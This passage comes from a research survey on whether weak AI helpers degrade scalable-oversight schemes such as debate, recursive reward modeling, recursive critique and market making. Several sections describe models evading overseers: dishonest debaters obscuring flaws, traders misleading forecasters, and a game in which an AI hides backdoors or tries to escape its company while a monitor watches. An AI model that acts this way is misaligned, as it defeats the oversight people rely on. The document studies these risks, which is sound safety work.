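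The dishonest debater can set this trap with very little effort, but the honest debater's task may be impossible. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will probably pick one that has no factor and lose. Training would then reward the debater who builds confusing arguments.

Prover-estimator debate changes the honest side's task. The prover answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

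In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and larger errors earn larger rewards. Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true but rules out all ten being true. Whichever part the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimator will be off by only 10 points. If the prover then splits that part in the same way, the next error will be about 1 point. The prover earns almost nothing because it cannot point to a serious mistake.

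This protection has a drawback for honest provers. An estimator can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving each part a slightly lower probability, and these reductions add up if the argument needs every part to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing.

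A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10. The claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, is more robust. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to remove the majority, so its *ρ* is 4. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

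The theorem shows how the protocol depends on the models' abilities. With *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every smaller question correctly expects to earn at least

1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1).

A prover who always gives the wrong answer earns at most *η*, an allowance for the estimator's remaining errors. For the protocol to favor honesty, *η* has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward, which is only 1/256 with a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds. The computation the estimator needs grows in proportion to 1/*η*², and each extra claim in a split multiplies it by about eight. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem's definition of stability.

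A weak prover and a weak estimator would therefore fail differently. A prover that knows the answer but can't support it with stable claims will lose the reward, much as a correct solution does under a harsh judge. That slows learning but does not reward falsehood. A weak estimator is more dangerous, because a dishonest prover may find large errors in its probabilities and exploit them.

### Small models did not learn the game

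*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first attempt to train language models in this protocol. Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in earlier debate experiments. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the person who judges the final, simple claims.

The estimator learned from the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after each batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch. They wanted to make the estimator reliable enough that the prover could gain only through good arguments.

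Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also did not improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

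Guan and Hou describe this as models exploiting the estimator or collapsing into uninformative strategies, and blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. Their measurements fit a simpler account, in which the models were too weak to play the game in the first place. The prover barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator. It received only about 20 updates in 100 rounds of training, and the feedback on its claims was noisy. The debates were also too short to contain the long, tangled arguments that the protocol is meant to handle, so the experiment did not test the protocol's resistance to obfuscation.

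The published results cover rewards and probabilities but not the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show whether the protocol did worse than direct judgment. A model that learns nothing stays about as good as it was, but misses whatever it would have gained from simpler feedback with the same computing power. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then keeping it fixed while the prover learns to split claims sensibly, and only then training the two together.

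## Do errors accumulate when weak models assist each level of recursive reward modeling?

A critic or a debater helps with one verdict at a time, but in recursive reward modeling, people use one model to help them train the next. The next model can therefore learn the helper's mistakes, which can affect every verdict it later helps with.

People judge only the first model's work unaided. Each model then helps them judge the next model's work on a harder task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, this help may include summarizing a long document, looking up background information, or solving a subproblem the person has split off.

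Suppose we want to train a model to write fantasy novels. A person would have to read each draft in full to grade it, which is far too slow for training. Assistants could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people could use ordinary feedback to train an assistant for it.

With each added level, the person does a smaller share of the work and leaves more of the detail to the models. In the break-even rule, this means *w* grows with each level, so a helper that is less accurate than the person does more damage at higher levels.

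### Iterated amplification and its helpless start

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a closely related scheme called iterated amplification, in which the assisted person answers questions instead of grading answers. The person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the improved model answers the smaller questions, so the person can answer slightly harder questions than before.

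Christiano and colleagues argue that when training begins and the model answers at random, the person and the model together are essentially equivalent to the person alone. The person can still answer the simplest questions, which gives the model something to learn from. This argument for graceful failure depends on random answers being easy to recognize and ignore. Weak language models today write fluent but wrong answers, which people follow much more readily.

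The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned these almost as fast as models trained on the true answers, even though their helpers started out untrained. But a hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split up the problems and combined the partial answers. The results therefore don't show what happens when a fallible person has to split up a messy task and decide which partial answers to believe.

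### What has to hold at each level

Recursive reward modeling assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, which isn't always true. Checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, although an explanation usually gives the judge something easier to check. The assisting model's job must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge.

The separate checks have to cover everything that matters. If no check covers some aspect of the result, the next model may change that aspect in any way that raises its reward. For example, a model trained to write novels, with assistants that check only plot, grammar and characters, could learn to copy its best passages from existing books.

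Finally, the person must judge better with the helper than without it. If all of these conditions hold at every level, one can argue for the whole hierarchy by induction, since each level relies on the one below it. If the helper doesn't improve the person's judgment at some level, the argument no longer supports the levels above. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors grow from level to level, and suggests using several helpers at once or training models to look for mistakes.

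*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether people can judge even the parts of a task. For example, judging whether a new model is secretly scheming might require judging how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts may disagree about its relevance, and a wrong answer could invalidate any conclusion that depends on the experiment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

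### Four levels, and three votes

Suppose there are four levels, each right 90% of the time, and the final verdict is right only if all four are. With no correction along the way, its accuracy is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

Whether this is harmful depends on how accurate the person would be without help. For someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, four levels still help, but a fifth lowers accuracy to 59%. For someone who would be right 70% of the time alone, only the first three levels are worthwhile, and they give 73% accuracy. Even with good helpers, then, too many levels can leave a person less accurate than they would be alone.

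The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out cases where two mistakes cancel. Suppose each level passes on a yes-or-no verdict and reverses it by mistake 10% of the time. A second reversal restores the right answer, so the final verdict is right about 70% of the time.

One way to correct errors is to ask three helpers at each level and take the majority. If each is right with probability *p* and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

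*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

When each helper is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, and four such levels together reach 89% instead of 66%. But when each helper is right 45% of the time on a question with two answers, the majority is right less than 43% of the time. Voting therefore gives no protection when helpers are wrong more often than right, which is when a scheme most needs it.

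### What the independence assumption hides

The 97% figure assumes that the helpers make mistakes independently of each other. Three copies of one model are unlikely to do so. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Even helpers with no shared quirks will tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose each is right 98% of the time on an easy 85% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Each averages 90%, but the majority reaches only 91%, because voting raises accuracy slightly on the easy questions and lowers it slightly on the hard ones. Over four levels, accuracy falls to 69%. A developer who measured only the average accuracy would have expected 89%.

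If all four levels of the chain go wrong on the same 10% of cases, the final verdict is right 90% of the time, compared with 66% if their mistakes were independent. However, no level can then catch another's errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that the models at different levels might share parameters or even be copies of one model, which makes shared mistakes likely.

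In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained larger student models on a weak teacher's answers to multiple-choice questions. The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B. In one version, they kept only questions on which two weak teachers agreed. Compared with choosing questions at random, this filter made almost no difference to the two smallest Qwen students and lowered the accuracy of the three largest by about one point. This may be because the teachers shared errors, or because they agreed mostly on easy questions, from which a large student has less to learn.

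Correction can work extremely well on tasks that split into small, checkable steps. A model that is 99.999% reliable at each step will finish a million-step task without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that finished such a task without a mistake by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. The system also discarded outputs whose form suggested that several attempts might share an error. Few of the judgments people need help with, such as whether a novel is any good, split into steps this small and checkable.

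### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the nearest thing to a full-scale trial. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they describe training two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, to summarize novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of these summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after three rounds of combining. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each stage. They never had to read the book because they could use the model's earlier summaries instead, which is why Wu and colleagues consider the method a form of recursive reward modeling.

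The method saved a lot of time. A person took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the split-up version.

People read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model earned a 6, and over 15% earned a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Reinforcement learning from people's comparisons clearly improved the large model over one that had only imitated examples, but improved the small one less. On a separate set of books, the small model's summaries scored 36.8 for word overlap with reference summaries, against 41.5 for a large model trained the same way.

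Quality fell as the summaries were combined, and whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than summaries from any single stage. At each stage, people compared a summary only with the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could receive a high rating.

In one case, the model read a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A person judging the next level would have had no reason to doubt this. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people check the book whenever the summaries seemed confusing, but the models of the time could not take in enough text for this.

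Poor summaries also made the human feedback less reliable. People agreed less often on which of two summaries was better when the text they were judging them against was less coherent. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the bottom level first and moved up only once its summaries looked reasonable. Further training at the bottom generally improved ratings one level up. Training on all levels, however, brought no improvement over training on the lowest two. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

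Errors accumulated in the experiment, but it can't show whether the scheme did worse than plain feedback. That comparison would have required people to read whole books to train a second model, which Wu and colleagues considered infeasible. They estimated that the same amount of human time would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

### Critiques of critiques

A different kind of recursion keeps the task whole and adds layers of review. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. A first-level critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads two of these critiques, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques.

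When people filled every role, accuracy rose with each level. On school mathematics questions, first answers were right 66% of the time, and three successive levels of critique raised this to 83%, 91% and 94%. Much of the gain came from the additional work, since a third-level critique builds on six earlier judgments. A majority vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much effort, was right 86% of the time, and a vote among three second-level critiques was right 91% of the time. The third level beat that second vote by only about two of the 64 questions.

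Wen and colleagues then had Qwen2.5 models write everything except the final critique, which a person wrote. The mathematics and English questions were difficult, and the models did better on them than the participants did.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Person reads two answers | Two critiques | Two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
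| Mathematics, 72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People did better with the models' help than alone in every case, and most of the gain came from seeing two answers. The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows, though only by one to three questions out of 64. So neither errors nor benefits built up noticeably.

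The smaller model got 46% of the mathematics questions right, barely better than people did, yet it still helped them. This result is less encouraging about weak helpers than it looks, because Wen and colleagues excluded every question that a model always got right or always got wrong in repeated attempts. The model would have misled people most consistently on the questions it always got wrong, so the experiment left out much of the danger it might have measured.

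Models mostly did not show the gains that people did. When a model wrote every level itself, its critiques were usually no more accurate than its first answers. Accuracy rose slightly on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On such questions from the MATH dataset, for example, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique and to 35.9% with three. Part of this gain may be an artifact, because choosing questions with low first scores makes a later improvement more likely by chance.

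On these harder questions, Wen and colleagues also recorded what a critic did with different inputs. When both answers were right, Qwen's first-level critique was right 98.4% of the time. When one was right and one wrong, it was right 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong, 1.1%. If each answer is right with probability *q*, independently of the other, the critique is right with probability

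0.984*q*² + 0.555 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.011(1 − *q*)².

For *q* = 30% this gives 33%, close to the change that Wen and colleagues measured on MATH. A critic like this accepts whatever the two answers agree on and chooses almost at random when they differ. Adding more levels of critique wastes computing power but does little damage. Gemma 2 9B was a worse critic, since its first-level critique was wrong 36% of the time even when both answers it read were right.

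### A chain of guards

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calculates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. People start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, they trust the second model and use it to oversee a third. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds.

Each step is a game between an overseer, the Guard, and the model that tries to evade it, the Houdini. The calculation gives each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

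1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability. The rating stays flat below some minimum ability, because the model can't really play. Above that minimum, the rating rises linearly with ability until more ability no longer helps.

In the simplest version, both sides' ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let *a* be the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini. If the final model is *g* points stronger than the first Guard, and *n* equal steps cover the difference, the chain succeeds with probability

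1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))^*n*.

The table works this out for a difference of 400 points.

| Number of steps | Guard has no advantage | Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

With a single step, the original trusted model oversees the strongest one directly, which corresponds to direct judgment. Adding steps improves oversight only if the game favors the overseer, and even then only up to a point. Without that advantage, each added step makes oversight worse.

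Engels and colleagues estimated real advantages by having 14 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o, play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates.

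For a 400-point difference in general ability, the predicted success rate of oversight is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates fall further as the difference grows.

These rates assume the best number of steps for each game. Since that number can be one, the chain can never do worse than direct oversight by the first Guard. But a developer would need to know the models' ratings to choose the best number, and a wrong choice can lower the chance of success from 9% to 2%, as in the table.

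The models played only single steps, and the rates for whole chains come from multiplying the single-step results, which assumes that the steps are independent. If a Guard missed a hidden flaw and its successor inherited the same blind spot, the real chain could do better or worse than predicted. The calculation also leaves out training. It treats a model that passes one step as fully trustworthy in the next, but in recursive reward modeling that model might be only partly reliable.

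### Partial tests with small models

No full test of recursive reward modeling with small models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would start with a weak assistant, continue for at least three levels, and also train a comparison model on direct judgments at every level. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence for both recursive reward modeling and debate is still limited.

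Uzunoğlu and colleagues came closest to the repeated training. They built a chain of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in which each model learned to solve chess puzzles from the previous model's answers. The chain reached 39.1%, against 38.1% when the weak teacher taught the strong student in a single step. Errors therefore didn't accumulate, but the intermediate models added only one percentage point.

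The result was 48.2% when each student learned only from answers that were probably right. To select them, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was correct. About 95% of the chess answers it selected were correct. Withholding the other answers is one way a weak helper can fail gracefully. But the network has to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and it became less reliable when the format of the task changed. No people took part, and the models supplied answers to imitate instead of helping anyone to judge.

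Other experiments test whether splitting a task lowers the ability a model needs. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a program split four tasks into simple choices, and models with as few as half a billion parameters scored about the same as far larger ones. On a task that the program did not split, 51 of one small model's 88 outputs contained no readable instruction. The task of naming a shape from its description could not be split, and accuracy on it ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. People had prepared the splits in advance, so the small models never had to split a task themselves.

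In *FormalJudge* (2026), a judge with 7 billion parameters turned a user's request into small requirements, and formal checking software then tested whether an agent had met them. The judge detected over 90% of deceptions by agents ten times its size. Most of the remaining errors arose when the model split the request into requirements or extracted the facts about what the agent had done. The software can't check a requirement that the model has left out.

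Splitting a task can also greatly reduce accuracy, even with strong models. *DAR* (2026) tested models on questions about what a set of rules requires, and had each model divide the work among copies of itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about airline rules fell from 86% when it answered directly to 12.5% when it split the work. On yes-or-no questions, splitting made little difference to GPT-5.1's accuracy and improved one other model's. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that deeper recursion lowered accuracy. In one case, a model spent over twelve minutes on repeated checks and then failed to give its answer in the required form. Neither experiment involved overseeing another model, but both show that splitting itself can cause errors.

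Errors seem to spread further when they are hard to notice. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced faults into chains of Claude agents that passed work to one another. Hidden errors and errors of meaning spread further in longer chains, with the average measure of spread rising from 0.93 with three stages to 4.67 with seven. Faults in the agents' tools did not spread, presumably because a failed tool is easy to notice. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single long train of thought has the same weakness. Recursion has an advantage here, because a model can discard its working after each part, so mistakes in that working don't affect its later work. But a person would need the discarded working to trace a mistake, and Wu and colleagues counted the ability to trace mistakes as a benefit of keeping all the lower-level summaries.

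Xu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence from human participants. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them, and passed the parts it was least sure of to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. They tested this on 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model alone was right on only about 38% of these, but unaided people did worse, at about 28%.

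Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on expert-level questions. Each gain was measured on 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy did not improve on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split each conversation by its subject matter, and that none of the parts covered whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, the split did not meet the requirement that the parts cover everything that matters, on the kind of task for which people most want oversight. Shi and colleagues still list as open questions which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the purpose of the oversight intact when they do.

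## What do market-style schemes do with a weak forecaster or a weak trader?

The schemes discussed so far train a model to produce answers that a judge will accept. Market making instead trains a model to forecast what a person would believe after hearing every argument that matters, and that forecast is its answer. A weak model can do harm by misleading the person during training, or by forecasting badly afterwards, when the person is no longer involved.

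### How market making works

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) starts with a yes-or-no question. A forecaster gives the probability that a human judge will say yes at the end of the procedure. A trader sees this forecast and writes a statement meant to change it as much as possible. The forecaster reads the statement and forecasts again, and the two repeat this until the forecast stops changing. The judge then reads all the trader's statements and gives a final probability.

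Let *f* be the forecast before a statement, *f*′ the forecast after it, and *b* the person's final probability. The forecaster's reward for *f* is

*b* log *f* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *b*. The trader's reward is |*f*′ − *f*|, the distance the forecast moved.

Suppose the first forecast is 70%. The trader earns 0.3 for an objection that lowers it to 40%, then 0.1 for a partial answer to the objection that raises it to 50%. Nothing else moves the forecast, and the person also ends at 50%. The opening forecast of 70% earned −0.78 and the final one −0.69, so training pushes the forecaster to forecast 50% from the start. After enough training, its first forecast should already account for anything the trader could say. The developer then discards the trader and questions the forecaster alone.

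The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Someone who could change the event's probability would profit most by moving it as far as possible from the current price. If the price holds steady while such people are free to act, it must already reflect what they could do. Hubinger wants the trader to maximize only the reward for its next statement, because a trader that planned ahead might hold back information to get more reward for it later.

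### If the trader has nothing to say

No published experiment seems to have trained both models in this way, so we can only reason about weak models from the rewards. The scheme fails most gracefully when the trader offers nothing useful and the person's opinion doesn't change. The final probability is then the person's unaided judgment, which the forecaster learns to predict, much as a reward model does in RLHF. The result is equivalent to plain human feedback but takes more resources.

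This only works if the person ignores the trader's empty statements. The trader earns a reward for moving the forecast in either direction, so when the forecast already favors the right answer, a misleading statement can earn more than an informative one. If the true answer is yes and the forecast is 80%, a true statement can raise it by at most 20 points, but a false one can lower it by up to 80. A strong trader would then earn a further reward by exposing its own falsehood, which would bring the forecast back up. A weak trader may be able to invent the falsehood but not refute it, which leaves the person's forecast less accurate than before.

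A forecast stops moving both when no good argument remains and when the trader has run out of ideas, so the stopping rule can't distinguish the two cases. Commenters on Hubinger's post pointed out that a person who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. One imagined an opening statement that persuades the person to read no further. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds could be worse on hard questions, since the forecaster would learn to predict a half-formed opinion.

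Hubinger proposes cross-examination to protect against lies. The trader can question a saved copy of itself from when it wrote an earlier statement, and earn a reward by pointing out a contradiction. But this too requires a capable trader.

### If the forecaster is easy to move

The trader's reward depends on how much the forecast changes, not on how much the person's view changes. Suppose the person is 80% sure of the right answer and the forecaster predicts this correctly. One decisive fact would make the person 95% sure, but the forecaster is too weak to interpret it and would move only to 82%. A sentence of impressive jargon would lower the forecast to 50%, though the person would ignore it. The trader earns 0.02 for the fact and 0.30 for the jargon, so it learns to write jargon.

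The person still ends at 80%, so the training signal is no worse than plain feedback, but the person never hears the fact. The forecaster loses reward whenever the jargon misleads it, so it should learn to ignore the jargon. If it is too weak to learn this, the developer gets a poor forecaster even though the person's judgments were sound.

A weak forecaster does more damage if the trader can quote it. Hubinger suggested letting the trader quote the forecaster in reply to the objection that market making is harder for the person than debate, because the person has to reach the right conclusion instead of just choosing the better of two arguments. For example, if the person can add only two numbers at a time, a trader would need roughly a thousand statements to establish the sum of a thousand numbers, while two debaters could settle it in about ten steps by narrowing down where they disagree.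 If the trader can quote the forecaster's sums for each half of the list, the person only has to add those two sums.

The person then has to trust forecasts they can't check. One commenter imagined a forecaster that gives 2 as the answer to 8 − 5. The trader can defend this by citing the forecaster's answer that 2 + 5 is 8, and defend that answer by citing the first. If the equations are too long to check, the person may accept this circular argument, and their verdict then trains the forecaster to repeat the mistake. With sums, the person can insist that each step refer to a shorter list of numbers, but most questions have no obvious order of difficulty.

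Capable models might not settle on the truth either. Once the forecaster can correctly predict the person's final opinion from the start, the trader can't move the forecast and earns nothing, so it may do better by becoming unpredictable. Hubinger replied that a trader that optimizes only its next statement would not do this, but acknowledged that it was unclear how to guarantee such a trader.

### Sixteen models in both roles

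In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a toy version and showed that openly available models could play the two roles. Holmes did not train the models or measure whether the scheme worked.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 16 models from three families. They used five tests: TruthfulQA, Scruples (a set of everyday dilemmas), a commonsense reasoning test, and the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS. In each trial, the same model played both forecaster and trader. The forecaster gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence, "without making up information", to raise or lower that probability as much as it could. The forecaster answered again, taking into account all the trader's sentences so far. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities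 were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgments.

The forecaster in this experiment answered the question itself instead of predicting a person's opinion. This made it in effect an AI judge with an adviser, and its first answer was direct judgment. Gho and colleagues measured how much its accuracy changed between its first and last answers. The table shows each model's average change over the five tests, calculated from their figures, and its worst and best results.

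| Model | Average change in points | Worst test | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +5.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +10.5 | +6.3 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +14.0 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | +8.3 | +2.8 | +20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +4.0 | +0.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | +6.5 | +0.4 | +13.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | +2.1 | −1.6 | +9.2 |
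| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | +3.9 | −1.6 | +17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +5.9 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.7 | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.8 | −3.3 | +0.5 |

The two smallest models changed by less than 2 points on every test, but this may not show graceful failure. Gho and colleagues report neither margins of error nor the models' starting accuracy. If the smallest models were close to guessing on these yes-or-no questions, they had little accuracy to lose. The changes could also be due to chance. If a tenth of the answers on an 800-question test flipped at random, the score would often change by 1 or 2 points.

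Of the 80 changes in accuracy, 22 were negative, though none was a drop of more than 3.5 points. Most of the gains came from the Qwen models. In the other two families, 20 of 45 changes were negative, so the trader's sentences lowered accuracy almost as often as they raised it.

Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 gained most because its training emphasizes step-by-step reasoning. If so, the gains may have come from giving the model more chances to think, with the trader contributing little. One could test this by comparing the results with those of a forecaster that reconsiders its answer without a trader. But extra attempts don't always help. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA when it revised its own answers.

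### An inverted U in one family of three

Gho and colleagues conclude that the gains rise and then fall as models get larger. Their explanation is that the smallest models can't use the arguments, while the largest are already too accurate or too confident to gain much. The Qwen results roughly fit this, with a peak at 8 billion parameters, although the 235-billion-parameter model gained more than the 32-billion one. The 235-billion-parameter model also gained 13 points on the dilemmas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models above 100 billion parameters stick to their first answers.

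The Llama results don't fit the inverted U, since the 8B model lost slightly and the 70B model gained most. In the GPT-4.1 series, the gains shrink as the models get larger, but the series has no weaker model that could show the rising half of the curve. Both gpt-oss models lost accuracy on average. So the inverted U describes one of the three families.

The design also can't show whether a weak forecaster or a weak trader limits the gains, because the two were always equally able. A strong trader never faced a weak forecaster, whose errors would be easiest to exploit. There was no human judge and no training, so the trader couldn't learn what moved the forecast. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides, and that a trader told to move a forecast as far as possible may use deception.

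The stopping rule was also loose. It counts successive forecasts of 60%, 50% and 40% as settled, even though the answer has just changed from yes to no and may still be moving.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't describe the debates or give separate results for them. They call market making consistently superior in one place and "equivalent or superior" in another, where they add that debate sometimes produced larger relative gains. If debate gained more and still finished lower, it must have started from a lower accuracy, and the difference in final accuracy would then be poor evidence that market making works better.

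### Paying for better decisions

Under Hubinger's rewards, a misleading statement can earn as much as a helpful one. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) instead proposes rewarding improvements in the person's decision, and estimating those improvements only once all the information is in.

The starting point is the information market, in which a buyer pays for facts that bear on a decision. The buyer can't tell what a fact is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterwards. An earlier proposal had an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it, but the agent may lack context. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40%, and another that would then lower it to 20%. If the payment depends on the immediate effect, the seller will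 reveal only the first fact, which has the larger effect.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the agent buy further information to help it decide whether the original information is worth buying. The agent can do the same for each further purchase, up to a fixed depth, and it keeps everything it has bought for the final decision. They prove that, on average, a perfectly rational buyer who doesn't yet know what is on offer does at least as well with this procedure as with any other of the same general kind.

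They adapt the idea for training AI models, where producing information is costly, in what they call the marginal value mechanism. Copies of a model take turns to add a piece of information or to add nothing. After each turn, the person notes what they would now decide. At the end, the person uses everything they have heard to estimate the value *V* of each of those decisions. The reward for a piece of information that cost *c* to produce is

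*V*(decision after it) − *V*(decision before it) − *c*.

Suppose a person is about to approve a correct program. One copy claims that the program has a bug, so the person decides to reject it. Another copy shows that the claim is false, and the person decides to approve it after all. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the false claim earns −1 and the correction earns +1, before costs. In market making, both would have earned a reward for moving the forecast. The new mechanism also works for any decision, including forecasting, where the person decides what probability to report.

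A copy that adds nothing earns zero, so one that recognizes it has nothing useful to offer does best by staying silent, and the person then decides alone. In theory, only the first copy speaks, and it gives the most valuable information it can find that no later copy could profitably add to. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that each copy can work out how the others would respond. If the models are weaker, the later copies may all fail to refute the false bug report. The person would then base their final estimate on that report, and the copy that made it would earn +1.

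Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the mechanism can fail even with ideal participants. In their example, a person prefers option A, but B is better. A cheap argument supports B, but a cheap reply counters it. A rebuttal to that reply could rescue the argument but costs 100, far more than the decision is worth. No copy will pay for it, so none offers the argument, and the person stays with A.

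This failure is graceful, since the person would have chosen A without help. But if A is better, a cheap false argument for B will do harm whenever it costs too much to refute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right information, but they have not proved it. Even that guarantee would protect less with weak models, which would probably find it harder to produce a good defense. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server for the information market, but they report no experiment on how models behave under the training mechanism.

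### Do weak models know when to stay out?

Recent experiments with prediction markets test whether models stay silent when they should. These markets have no judge. Models bet on answers, and the payouts depend on the true answer. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes settling bets by the evidence that traders submit.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed payouts that give a weak model a reason to stay out. Each model submits a forecast and a stake *w*. If it expects to score *A* points better than the others, its expected payout is

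*wA* − *cw*²,

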